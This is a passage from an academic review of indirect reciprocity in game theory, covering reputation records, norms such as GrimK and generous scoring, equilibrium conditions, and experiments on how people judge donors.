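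People have no reason to lie about their partner's behaviour if the report doesn't affect their own record, but with outcome records it does. If Alice has cheated Carol, she could protect her standing by claiming that Carol defected too. Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could obtain truthful reports of this kind.

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that players who live long enough almost never cooperate if they can add or remove signals in their records. Long lives help cooperation in the model of Clark and colleagues, where nobody can tamper with a record, but not if people can improve their records without behaving better.

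### Looking at a partner's previous action

In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) replace reputations in the donation game with a short record of behaviour. Each person carries a two-letter label, with C for helping and D for refusing. The first letter is their own last action as donor, and the second is what the recipient of that action had done in the round before. DC means that someone refused to help a person who had just helped, and DD means that they refused to help a person who had just refused. The record is interdependent because it includes the recipient's earlier action towards someone else.

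A donor can help or refuse for each of the four labels, which gives 2⁴ = 16 strategies. People who intend to help fail to do so at rate η, and people misread labels at the same rate. More successful strategies become more common. Gaudeul and colleagues found exactly three stable equilibria or sets of equilibria. The ranges below apply when errors are very rare.

- Everyone always defects. This is stable at any ratio of b to c.
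- If b > 5c, unconditional helpers coexist with donors who refuse only people labelled DC.
- If b is between 2c and 5c, two more strategies join them. Some donors refuse only DD, and others refuse both DC and DD.

At η = 5 per cent, cooperation already requires b to exceed about 2.3c.

Unconditional helpers survive because donors can misread labels. If Alice sees DC and refuses, she saves c. But the person may really be CC, in which case Alice gets the label DC and some donors will refuse her. This risk shrinks as unconditional helpers become more common. When b = 10c and errors are very rare, the two strategies earn the same when about 56 per cent of people help unconditionally.

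Refusing only people labelled DC resembles Simple Standing, but the label covers only a short history. If Bob refuses someone who deserved it and Alice then refuses Bob, Simple Standing counts Bob as good and Alice as bad. Donors who refuse only DC would excuse Alice, because her label would be DD.

Gaudeul and colleagues tested the theory with 168 participants in Göttingen. In groups of 12, participants made 11 decisions, each with a new partner. The benefit was 25 points and the cost was 5 or 10. In rounds 5 and 11, participants stated what they would do for each of the four labels, which revealed their whole strategy.

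In round 11, 77 per cent of participants used one of the four strategies predicted for these costs. Gaudeul and colleagues estimate that participants made mistakes in about 7.5 per cent of decisions, and at that rate the result is consistent with everyone intending to use one of the four. But this is a loose test, because the four strategies are all those that help anyone who helped last time, however they treat people who refused. Mistakes can't explain the 18 participants who never helped, since most people who chose this strategy in round 5 chose it again in round 11.

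The theory also predicts how many people will help someone with each label. The table compares the round 11 answers with the predictions from the paper's formulas at an error rate of 7.5 per cent.

| Label of the recipient | Cost 5: predicted | Cost 5: observed | Cost 10: predicted | Cost 10: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 100% | 92% | 100% | 77% |
| CD | 100% | 82% | 100% | 77% |
| DC | 9% | 43% | 51% | 44% |
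| DD | 94% | 42% | 52% | 38% |

At the lower cost, nearly everyone should have excused people who had refused a refuser (DD), and hardly anyone should have excused people who had refused a helper (DC). Participants knew the context of each refusal, but most did not use it, and overall they treated the two groups almost identically. Of the 168 participants, only 16 refused just DC, while 19 refused just DD, 46 refused both and 48 helped everyone.

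## Records of a person's own actions only

Most participants in the Göttingen experiment ignored the context of a refusal. A community could do the same by recording only each person's own actions. In the donation game, no length of record makes up for the missing context, even though someone who has refused once in a hundred encounters is probably not a defector.

As with image scoring, if the verdict does not depend on the recipient's reputation Y, the reward for helping, [R(X,Y,C) − R(X,Y,D)]Δv, is the same for good and bad recipients, so a donor cannot strictly prefer to help one and refuse the other.

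The same is true of longer records. The reward for helping becomes the difference between the donor's future payoffs after helping and after refusing. This difference may depend on the donor's whole history but not on the recipient's, so in a strict equilibrium nobody's record affects how others treat them. Since a good record brings no benefit, every donor does best to refuse.

Three-level image scoring and tolerant scoring seemed to escape this problem only because those models compared a limited set of rules.

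### When cooperation costs less with a cooperative partner

The argument assumes that helping costs the same whoever the recipient is. In other games, the cost can depend on what the partner does. Economists usually scale the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that each player earns 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator earns −l. Cooperating therefore costs g if the partner cooperates and l if the partner defects.

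In the exchange of gifts with b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation earns each player 2. A lone defector earns 3, or 1.5 times as much, so g = 0.5. A lone cooperator loses 1, which is half of what mutual cooperation earns, so l = 0.5. In this game g and l always both equal c/(b − c), because giving lowers the giver's payoff by c whatever the partner does.

In 2021 Clark and colleagues proved that if g is at least l, Always Defect is the only strict equilibrium with any own-action record. In a strict equilibrium, two players with identical records must choose the same action when they meet. If both cooperate, each prefers cooperating with a cooperator, and must also prefer cooperating with a defector, because cooperating then sacrifices no more payoff. If both defect, the same reasoning in reverse shows that they also defect against cooperators. So each player treats all partners alike, and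 again records have no value.

If g is less than l, which economists call strategic complementarity, a record can work without context. Let P be the future loss from one more recorded defection. Players will cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors if g < P < l. As an example of strategic complementarity, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, give predator mobbing, which is less dangerous for each animal when others join in.

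Price competition is another example. Suppose two shops compete for a sale and can charge 10 or 6, with the cheaper shop making the sale and equal prices splitting the revenue. If both charge 10, each earns 5, and if both charge 6, each earns 3. A shop that charges 6 instead of 10 gains 1 if its rival charges 10, but 3 if its rival charges 6. In scaled payoffs, g = 0.5 and l = 1.5. (Cooperation here means keeping prices high, which is bad for customers.)

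### Tolerating a limited number of defections

Clark and colleagues (2020) studied a strategy they call GrimK. Each record counts its holder's defections, starting from zero. Two players cooperate if both counts are below K, and otherwise both defect. Counts never fall, so players who reach K stay in bad standing for life. With probability ε, the system records cooperation as defection.

A good player's count also rises when they defect against a bad player, because the record doesn't show that the defection was justified. K must therefore be large enough to allow for justified defections as well as errors. If K is too small, few players remain in good standing, and good standing is not worth protecting. If it is too large, newcomers can cheat many times before anyone punishes them.

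When lives are long and errors are rare, two comparisons determine what share h of players can be in good standing.

- A newcomer who cheats a good player gains g. The extra mark matters only if the newcomer lives long enough to reach K, which happens with probability 1 − h. It then shortens their time in good standing by 1/(1 − h) rounds on average, each worth h. The expected loss is (1 − h) × h/(1 − h) = h, so cheating doesn't pay if g < h.
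- A player with K − 1 marks who meets a bad partner is supposed to defect, even though this ends their good standing. They could instead cooperate, lose l and keep future payoffs worth h/(1 − h). Defecting is better if l > h/(1 − h), or h < l/(1 + l).

GrimK can therefore sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l), and the share of good players can approach but not exceed l/(1 + l). If g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, this upper bound is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.714. At that share, two good players meet in about 51 per cent of encounters, and the rest end in mutual defection. Clark and colleagues proved that no other strategy with permanent punishment and mutual cooperation only between good players does better in this limit.

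The next table shows the effect of K for the same payoffs when lives last five rounds on average and ε is 2 per cent. It uses the exact conditions from Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*. The newcomer's loss must exceed g = 0.5, and what a player with K − 1 marks could save by cooperating must be below l = 2.5.

| K | Records at the start | Good players in the long run | Newcomer's loss from a mark | Value of keeping good standing at K − 1 marks | Equilibrium? |
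|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 25% | 0.24 | 0.24 | no |
| 2 | all bad | 65% | 0.61 | 1.03 | yes |
| 2 | all clean | 99% | 0.41 | 3.40 | no |
| 3 | any | nearly 100% | 0.02 | 3.62 | no |

With K = 2, the outcome depends on the starting records. If everyone starts with a clean record, good players rarely meet anyone they have to punish, so their counts stay low. But newcomers then have too little reason to avoid a mark, and players who are one mark from the limit would rather cooperate with a defector than take that mark.

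This feedback also makes the limit of 0.714 less secure. By the same formulas, when lives are long and errors rare, steady states with more than about 63 per cent good players are unstable unless the share is close to 100 per cent. A small increase in good players reduces justified defections, so counts rise more slowly and the share of good players keeps growing, past the point where the strategy is an equilibrium. The highest share that would recover from small disturbances is therefore about 63 per cent, at which two good players meet in 40 per cent of encounters.

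Clark and colleagues also extended GrimK to public goods games with several players. Players contribute only if all their current partners are in good standing. Again, a player must lose sufficiently less by contributing when the others contribute.

### Anticipating the partner and cooperating with everyone

Clark and colleagues (2021) found strategies that bring cooperation close to 100 per cent. They classify players by how they treat others. "Preciprocators" cooperate with partners they expect to cooperate and defect against those they expect to defect. "Supercooperators" cooperate with everyone, including partners who will defect against them. Defectors never cooperate. A player can move between these types as their record changes.

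If g is below both 1 and l, it is enough to divide each history into interleaved threads, as with outcome records. A player who has a defection on record in a thread defects for the rest of that thread, and everyone else is a preciprocator. Let m be the number of further rounds that a player can expect in the current thread. When errors are rare, m must meet three conditions:

- m > g, because someone who cheats gains g and loses about m rounds of mutual cooperation.
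- m < l, because a good player who meets a bad one must prefer to defect and lose good standing.
- m < 1, because each bad player makes about m others bad. The bad player's later partners defect in return, and their records don't show why.

A suitable m exists whenever g is below both l and 1. Suppose g = 0.5, l = 2.5 and players live for 100 rounds on average. If players consider only what happened 90 rounds ago, 180 rounds ago and so on, m is about 0.68. One error then leads to about three bad records, including the first. As errors become rarer, the share of good players approaches one. GrimK without threads cannot achieve this, because its justified defections accumulate over a whole lifetime.

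If g is 1 or more, bad records would spread too far under this strategy, so Clark and colleagues use supercooperators. In each thread, players start as defectors and become preciprocators after a set number of recorded defections. When they are one mark from permanent bad standing, they become supercooperators, and after that mark they defect for good. Unlike players this close to the limit under GrimK, supercooperators don't have to punish defectors, so only errors can add the final mark. As a result, fewer players end up in permanent bad standing, and preciprocators have fewer people to punish.

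There can't be too many supercooperators. If they make up a share s of the population, someone who always defects earns s(1 + g), which must be less than 1, the most that a newcomer could expect from following the strategy. Preciprocators, whose share is p, must also prefer cooperating with cooperators, which requires

p + s(l − g) > g.

When g is at least 1, the left side can exceed g only if s is positive. If s takes its largest possible value, 1/(1 + g), and everyone else is a preciprocator, the left side equals l/(1 + g). Cooperation requires this to exceed g, so l must be greater than g + g².

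Clark and colleagues proved that these conditions are exact for strict, coordination-proof equilibria when records contain errors and lives are long.

| Payoffs | Cooperation in the limit of rare errors |
|---|---|
| g ≥ l | none |
| g < l and g < 1 | nearly full |
| g ≥ 1 and g < l ≤ g + g² | none |
| g ≥ 1 and l > g + g² | nearly full, with supercooperators |

The shops that choose between 10 and 6 meet the condition in the second row. If the lower price is 8 instead, both earn 5 at the high price and 4 at the low one, so undercutting is much more tempting relative to what they gain from cooperation. Then g = 3 and l is only 4, far below the required 12, so only Always Defect remains. Outcome records can sustain cooperation in both cases.

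### An option to walk away

In a record of only a person's own actions, justified defection and cheating both appear as D, so observers cannot tell them apart. The problem disappears if players can punish with an action that nobody would use to cheat.

Clark and colleagues add an exit option to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player exits, both earn less than they would from mutual cooperation. In the gift exchange, exiting could mean that no gifts change hands and both earn nothing. Players in good standing cooperate with each other and exit when they meet someone in bad standing. Only defection counts against a player's record. Exit needs no penalty because a player who exits when their partner would have cooperated already harms themselves.

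Clark and colleagues call exit an unprofitable punishment. Exit supports cooperation even when g ≥ l, including in gift exchange. For the equilibrium to be strict, someone whose partner exits must also do slightly better by exiting than by trying to deal with that partner.

Some researchers have argued that people could not enforce cooperation through punishment without some concern for others, partly because justified punishment is hard to distinguish from an attack. Others think people mostly avoid cheats rather than punish them. Clark and colleagues consider their result consistent with the second view, since people who avoid a defector don't need to judge why that person defected.

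Players can also make a defection recognisable by visibly giving up some of their own payoff. Suppose g = 1.5 and l = 2. A player who defects and destroys 1.7 of their own payoff does worse than by cooperating if the partner cooperates, but better if the partner defects. Defections of this kind can therefore be excused and ordinary ones penalised. Without this option, cooperation is impossible at these payoffs (third row of the table). The method still requires g < l, so it doesn't help in the exchange of gifts.

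### Equilibria that are not strict

Earlier work obtained cooperation from own-action records in more games by accepting weaker equilibria. Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, constructed an equilibrium in which players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so they can treat people with different records differently.

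In the exchange of gifts with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1, long-lived players could cooperate with everyone who cooperated last time and with two-thirds of those who defected. Defecting then saves 1 now but lowers the chance of receiving 3 in the next round by one-third, so players do equally well whether they cooperate or defect. Generous scoring, a norm for the donation game, relies on the same indifference.

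Takahashi showed that the equilibrium survives mistakes in choosing actions. But players who are indifferent gain nothing by finding out what their partner did. Awaya (2014) showed in *Community enforcement with observation costs* that Takahashi's result therefore fails if looking up a partner's past lowers a player's payoff even slightly, though players who can also communicate may still be able to cooperate.

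Heller and Mohlin (2018) raised another objection in *Observations on Cooperation* by adding a few people who follow fixed strategies regardless of payoff. A partner who has defected before is then more likely to defect again, which changes how much a player loses by cooperating unless g = l. Players are no longer indifferent, so the equilibrium no longer holds. If g = l, it can survive, but a small group of people who deviate together can still displace it.

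Heller and Mohlin's own equilibrium works when g < l. Players are infinitely patient, and before each encounter they see k random actions from their partner's whole past. When k is at least 2, essentially one pattern of behavior supports full cooperation. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate.

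The mixed response to a single defection is necessary. If everyone excused it, players could occasionally defect at almost no risk, since a partner would rarely see two defections in the same sample. If everyone punished it, each defection would cause about k more, and defection would spread.

Heller and Mohlin work out the equilibrium for g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, when the few committed people choose at random. A partner with one visible defection is one of them with probability 1/3, and so defects with probability 1/6. Defecting against this partner gains (1/6) × 3 + (5/6) × 1 = 4/3 on average. On average two later partners see the defection, and the player loses 4 each time one of them responds by defecting. If a share q of them do, the expected loss is 8q. This equals the gain when q = 1/6, so one player in six punishes a single defection. If more did, punishing would earn a lower payoff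 than forgiving, and the share of punishers would fall.

The two shops with prices of 10 and 8 could cooperate in this way, although they have no strict, coordination-proof equilibrium with cooperation. Heller and Mohlin's players are indifferent only after seeing a single defection, and they have unlimited patience and no newcomers to replace them. When g > l, however, Heller and Mohlin also find that defection is the only stable outcome, provided players respond only to the sample they see. If players can also use their own past experience, the result rules out only full cooperation.

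More information can prevent cooperation in this model. If players see both actions in each sampled encounter, cooperation is possible when g < (l + 1)/2, which for the exchange of gifts means b > 2c. The extra information helps in some games with g ≥ l but prevents cooperation between the shops, for which g = 3 and (l + 1)/2 = 2.5. Cooperation becomes possible in every prisoner's dilemma if observers see a player's action only when that player's partner cooperated. Justified defections, those against defectors, are then left out of the player's record, though whoever keeps the record still has to know what the partner did.

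Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021), in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, tested whether people cooperate more when they can see a partner's past actions, using a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and monetary incentives. They found that this information may not improve cooperation by itself, and estimated that some participants always defected.

### Records that expire or that people can edit

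A community could also let old offences expire, so that errors don't lead to permanent punishment. *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) studies this in a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then default. Defaulters should be excluded only temporarily, but precise records make temporary exclusion hard to sustain.

Suppose a default stays on record for five rounds. A borrower one round away from a clean record has a strong reason to repay, because another default would restart the exclusion. Lenders therefore profit by trusting that borrower a round early. But if borrowers regain trust after four rounds, those who have been excluded for three have the same reason to repay, and so on until exclusion disappears. Bhaskar and Thomas show that trust therefore fails in every equilibrium that survives small private differences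 in payoffs.

Less precise records can solve the problem. If a record shows only that someone defaulted at some point in the last five rounds, nobody can tell which defaulters are about to regain a clean record. Some people with this record defaulted recently and are more likely to default again, so it can be better not to trust anyone who has it.

Letting people edit their own records can instead limit how many times they cooperate. In Pei's model, players can erase the signal that an action has just produced, and they cooperate to add good signals. A player's expected future payoff can never fall, because erasing the latest signal always preserves the current record. To be worthwhile, each act of cooperation must therefore raise that payoff, which has an upper limit. Suppose g = l = 0.5 and players value a payoff in the next round at 95 per cent of one now. By Pei's formula, they can't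 be motivated to cooperate more than about 76 times, even if they live for 10,000 rounds.

Erasing also reverses the role of g and l. Players who have reached the highest future payoff always defect, so others can reward them only by cooperating with a defector. If g < l, a player gives up more payoff by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator, so anyone willing to do it would cooperate with everybody else too. Players with the best records would then receive no better treatment than those with the worst. Pei finds that cooperation therefore fails in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

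If g > l, a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than by cooperating with a cooperator, and some cooperation is possible. In Pei's example, "juniors" have never cooperated and "seniors" have done so at least once. Seniors defect against everyone. Juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other, to become seniors. Players must live long enough for becoming a senior to be worthwhile, but not so long that seniors vastly outnumber the juniors who cooperate with them.

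### How much history buyers need

Online selling is a simpler case because only the seller is tempted to cheat. A buyer who refuses to deal with a bad seller isn't taking advantage of anyone, so the system doesn't need to record why the buyer refused. Clark and colleagues note that a record of the seller's own actions can always support honest trade if the limits on the number of bad ratings are suitable.

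Even so, publishing more than the latest rating may add nothing. Dellarocas (2003) reached this result in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, which analysed systems like eBay's, where buyers report a good or bad outcome and the site publishes totals of recent ratings. Santos and colleagues compared this result with their own.

Suppose a seller can save c by making no effort, but this raises the chance of a bad rating from 5 to 55 per cent. A seller with the best possible profile can't gain from another good rating, so only the fear of a bad one can motivate effort. To do so, a bad rating must reduce the seller's future profit by at least 2c, since 0.5 × 2c = c. Sellers who make the effort still get a bad rating 5 per cent of the time, so they lose at least 0.1c per sale on average. Buyers can impose the 2c loss at once or spread it over many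 later sales, but a longer history doesn't reduce it.

Dellarocas later published this line of work as *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* (2005). The analysis assumes that buyers already know every seller's costs and abilities, so ratings serve only to discourage cheating. If sellers also differ in skill or honesty, a single rating is a poor way to tell them apart, and a longer history can help.

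## Generous norms and memory of one's own dealings

Takahashi's equilibrium for own-action records works because players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) describes generous scoring, a norm that makes donors indifferent in the donation game. It is the counterpart of generous tit-for-tat, in which two people who meet repeatedly each help if the other helped last time, and sometimes even if the other refused.

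### Forgiving just often enough

Under generous scoring, observers judge everyone who helps as good and forgive a refusal with probability q. Donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones. With public assessment and assessment errors at rate μ, helping rather than refusing raises the donor's chance of a good reputation by (1 − 2μ)(1 − q), whoever the recipient is. A good reputation is worth b, as under any norm that ignores the donor's own reputation and has this action rule. Donors are therefore indifferent if

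(1 − 2μ)(1 − q)b = c, or q = 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b].

If b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, then q = 1 − 1/2.94 ≈ 0.66, so observers forgive about two refusals in three. With errors included, a donor is rated good with probability 0.990 after helping and 0.657 after refusing. The difference is one third, the same as in Takahashi's example with these payoffs.

The next table shows what rare deviators and followers of the norm earn over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

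| Behaviour | Share of time good | Benefit received | Cost paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | 65.7% | 1.970 | 0 | 1.97 |
| Follows the norm | 98.5% | 2.955 | 0.985 | 1.97 |
| Always helps | 99.0% | 2.970 | 1 | 1.97 |

Any other rare deviator also earns 1.97, because each act of help raises a player's future payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the current one. Generous scoring is therefore an equilibrium, and Schmid and colleagues show that this holds against every possible deviation, including strategies that use far more information. But because deviators do no worse, the norm isn't evolutionarily stable.

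Since q can't be negative, b must be at least c/(1 − 2μ). Simple Standing and Stern Judging have the same threshold, but under those norms a deviator earns strictly less.

### Other norms that equalise payoffs

Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm an equalizer if

[R(X,Y,C) − R(X,Y,D)] Δv = c

in all four contexts, where R again includes the effect of errors. This is their condition for evolutionary stability with the inequality replaced by an equals sign.

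Their second example, cautious scoring, uses the recipient's reputation. Donors who meet a good recipient are judged as under generous scoring. If the recipient is bad, helping earns a good reputation only with probability c/[(1 − 2μ)b], and refusing always deserves a bad one. With the numbers above, every deviator again earns the same payoff as the followers, but that payoff is now 1 instead of 1.97. Donors who refuse a bad recipient become bad themselves, as under Shunning, so only half the population is good at any time.

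An equalizer can also use the donor's own reputation. Suppose observers always approve when a good donor helps but only half the time when a bad donor helps, and refusing lowers the chance of approval by the same amount for both. A bad reputation then lasts longer, which raises Δv from 3 to about 5.9 by the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues. A smaller difference in the chance of approval between helping and refusing is then enough to make donors indifferent, so observers can forgive 83 per cent of good donors' refusals. Everyone earns 1.94, slightly less than under generous scoring, because people whom observers wrongly label bad take longer to recover.

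### Own experience and reputation in one model

Alice may have dealt with Bob before. If he helped her last time but has since refused to help Carol, she has to decide which of the two matters more. Schmid and colleagues built a model that covers both kinds of evidence. In each round, two of n people meet at random and each decides whether to pay c to give the other b. Everyone else watches, but misperceives each action with probability ε. People never misperceive what a partner did to them. Opinions are private, and a strategy consists of four probabilities:

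- y is the chance of considering a stranger good.
- p is the chance of considering someone good after they helped.
- q is the chance of considering someone good after they refused.
- λ is the chance of updating an opinion after watching the person deal with somebody else.

With λ = 0, people use only their own dealings with the partner, which is direct reciprocity. With λ = 1, they respond to the partner's latest action towards anyone, including themselves.

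Let δ be the probability that two people who have just met will meet again. An equilibrium with full cooperation requires y = p = 1 and exactly the right amount of forgiveness, so that donors are indifferent:

1 − q = {[1 + (n − 2)δλ]/[1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)λ]} × c/(δb).

Cooperation is possible if the right side is at most 1. The table applies this condition to a population of 50 with b = 3 and c = 1.

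| | Own dealings only (λ = 0) | All dealings (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | generous tit-for-tat | generous scoring |
| Minimum δ | c/b | c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)] |
| Minimum δ if ε = 1% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Minimum δ if ε = 34% | 0.33 | 0.93 |

Generous scoring works even if two people will almost certainly never meet again, as long as observers see reasonably well. If observers misperceive 35 per cent of actions, generous scoring fails at any δ. Generous tit-for-tat needs repeated meetings but is unaffected by what outsiders see. It is protected from errors only because people are assumed never to misread their own dealings. If errors are equally common in both kinds of observation, reputation can sustain cooperation whenever people's own experience can.

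In a large population, the forgiveness that generous scoring requires approaches 1 − c/[(1 − 2ε)b], which is the formula for public assessment with ε in place of μ. Private opinions therefore cause much less trouble under generous scoring than under Stern Judging. Observers may disagree about Bob, but they don't use their opinion of him to judge Alice, so their disagreement about him can't make them disagree about her.

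### When each source prevails

People may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so Schmid and colleagues simulated 50 people who usually copied more successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one, with b = 5 and c = 1. People could respond to either their own dealings with a partner or all of that partner's dealings.

Defection prevailed when pairs met about 1.4 times on average and observers misperceived 10 per cent of actions. With about ten meetings per pair and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, most people cooperated on the basis of reputation. With about a thousand meetings and an error rate of 1 per cent, they relied on their own experience.

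Relying on one's own experience was more effective in very long games even when observers made no mistakes, again because reputations leave out the context of a refusal. Suppose followers make up a fifth of a large population, the rest always defect, and followers forgive one refusal in three. The formulas of Schmid and colleagues for a very long game without errors give defectors 0.33 per encounter whether followers use their own experience or reputations. Followers who use only their own experience always help each other and earn 0.53. Followers who use reputations see one another refuse defectors and count it as an offence, so they consider each other good only 59 per cent of the time and earn 0.21, less than the defectors.

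Reputation-based cooperation therefore needs a large majority of cooperators, which makes it sensitive to people switching to random strategies. It declined quickly once more than about one person per generation did so, while cooperation based on people's own experience hardly changed.

Schmid and colleagues also tested the leading eight norms, with 5 per cent of third-party actions misperceived. A single defector or unconditional helper did no better than the followers of any of these norms when the followers judged people only by their own dealings with them. When the followers also used what they saw of others' dealings, at least one of these two strategies could invade under each norm.

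### Whether using both sources helps

Using both sources doesn't widen the range of conditions under which full cooperation is an equilibrium in this model. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the required value of 1 − q falls throughout if δ is below 1 − 2ε and rises throughout if δ is above it, so the requirement is always easiest to meet at λ = 0 or λ = 1. Schmid and colleagues also prove that when errors are rare, no strategy, however complex, can sustain full cooperation if neither generous tit-for-tat nor generous scoring can.

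Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, added a third source, people's experience with everyone they meet. Under this "generalized" reciprocity, Alice is more willing to help Bob if Carol has just helped her. It requires the same δ > c/b as own experience but allows much less forgiveness. With n = 50, b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, people who rely on their own dealings with a partner can forgive up to 63 per cent of refusals, while those who rely on generalized reciprocity can forgive less than 4 per cent. This is because the effect of a refusal is spread over many people, so little of it returns to the person who refused. Some equilibria combine all three sources, but people must be less forgiving the more they rely on the third.

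*Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these results extend beyond the donation game, and finds that generous scoring does not. In the donation game g = l, meaning that the cost of cooperating does not depend on the partner's action. If observers make errors and there are more than two people, any departure from this equality destroys every equilibrium in which people respond to a partner's actions towards others without considering the context. The proof constructs a deviator who remembers more and gains by slightly changing how often they cooperate after one particular sequence of events.

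Cooperation returns if people also consider what was done to the partner in that encounter, as with an outcome record. For one prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1 and one-sided defection 5 to the defector and 0 to the victim, Hübner and colleagues computed the following strategy for λ = 0.5:

- Always cooperate with someone who cooperated last time.
- Cooperate with probability 0.67 if they defected against a defector.
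- Cooperate with probability 0.33 if they defected against a cooperator.

In simulations, 100 random deviators all earned the same against this strategy, apart from sampling noise.

Without errors, their condition for any prisoner's dilemma is δ > m/[m + 1 + (n − 2)λ], where m is the larger of g and l. If 50 shops compete in random pairs and choose between prices of 10 and 8, so that g = 3 and l = 4, δ must be above 0.8 when each shop uses only its own dealings and above 0.08 when it uses everyone's. A mixture of sources requires a δ between these two values, so again it does no better than the better source alone. In donation games, considering the context does not widen the range in which an equalizer exists.

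Combining sources worked better in a simulation of gossip. In *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 100 agents build up positive or negative relationships and ask others about a potential partner. Some agents listen only to friends, meaning those who have mostly cooperated with them. These agents resisted defectors whether they favoured their own experience or their friends' advice, but when they relied mostly on either one alone, they often failed to recognise other cooperators. Large-scale, stable cooperation emerged when they usually cooperated if either source recommended it.

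Agents who also trusted the enemies of their enemies cooperated more at first. But when they gave priority to others' opinions, they split into two hostile camps, and defectors could drive them out.

These results are compatible with the proof of Schmid and colleagues. Cavaliere and colleagues only let agents follow one of these two approaches or always defect, and didn't ask whether any other strategy would earn more. A second source of information can help people find cooperative partners even if it doesn't change the conditions under which cooperation is an equilibrium.

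### How equilibria based on indifference respond to drift

When deviators do as well as everyone else, their number can grow by chance. Take generous scoring with b = 3 and c = 1. Defectors ignore reputations, so if they make up a share x of the population, a good reputation is worth only (1 − x)b. An act of help still lowers the helper's payoff by 1 but now brings back only 1 − x. With 10 per cent defectors, followers earn 1.68 and defectors 1.77. Defectors therefore have no advantage while they are extremely rare, but they gain one once they are common enough to affect what others earn.

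Stricter observers offer only limited protection. If they forgave 60 per cent of refusals instead of 66, each act of help would bring back about 1.18, and followers would earn more than defectors as long as less than 15 per cent of the population ignored reputations. But unconditional helpers, who also ignore reputations, would then earn slightly more than followers, so their share would grow until it reached 15 per cent and donors were indifferent again.

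*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable in repeated games where players observe each other's actions imperfectly and privately. In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's strategy is optimal whatever the opponent has observed so far. For most payoffs, these equilibria also fail a weaker test, which allows a few deviators to do as well as the rest of the population but not better.

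However, evolutionary stability is a strict standard for repeated games. Hübner and colleagues note that no strategy meets it in an infinitely repeated game without errors. In practice, how long cooperation lasts depends on which deviators arise and how quickly selection removes them.

In the simulations of Schmid and colleagues, cooperation often broke down but also returned. With about ten meetings per pair and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, players cooperated 77 per cent of the time. Cooperation fell to 53 per cent when selection was ten times weaker and to 62 per cent when it was ten times stronger. Stronger selection made both highly cooperative and highly uncooperative populations more common, but the uncooperative ones increased faster.

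Adding generalized reciprocity made drift more damaging. Pal and colleagues simulated pairs who met about a thousand times, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and new strategies appearing very rarely. Without generalized reciprocity, people cooperated most of the time by relying on their own experience with each partner. With it, these cooperators could be replaced by chance by people who helped whenever their last partner, whoever it was, had helped them, because both groups nearly always cooperated and earned the same. Defectors then exploited the newcomers, and cooperation seldom recovered.

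More experimentation reversed this result. When about one in ten updates was a switch to a random strategy, cooperation based on players' own experience became dominant and took longest to displace. With much more or much less experimentation, the cooperation rate fell to about 50 per cent.

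## How people judge when they know the donor's reputation

The theory shows which norms could sustain cooperation, but people may not judge by them. To follow a third-order norm, people have to find out more than whether someone helped, let the extra information change their opinion of that person, and act on that opinion. They might do one of these without the others, so we should consider the evidence on each separately.

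### Whether people look for the context

Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation-based cooperation*, had 160 people play a donation game for money in groups of ten. In each of 100 rounds, donors could give up 200 points so that an anonymous recipient gained 250. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In 12 of the 16 groups, they could also click on one of these decisions to see the record of the person the recipient had helped or refused. Clicking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

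Donors requested context in roughly a third of the decisions in which they could. They asked mainly about refusals, which made up fewer than half of all decisions but accounted for 62.5 per cent of the requests when the information was free and 87.5 per cent when it wasn't. Requests were most frequent when the recipient had sometimes helped and sometimes refused, so donors seem to have used the context to settle doubtful cases.

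Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, let 152 Japanese students look at up to four of ten facts about each recipient for free. Five facts were the recipient's latest actions, and the other five showed how helpful the targets of those actions had been. The most common choice, in 38 per cent of rounds, was two facts of each kind. Students looked only at actions in 25 per cent of rounds and at nothing in 14 per cent, so they looked at information about the targets in about six rounds out of ten.

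People therefore look for second-order information. Neither experiment tested whether they would also look up what the donor's reputation was just before the act, as a third-order norm requires.

### Judging a refusal to help a bad person

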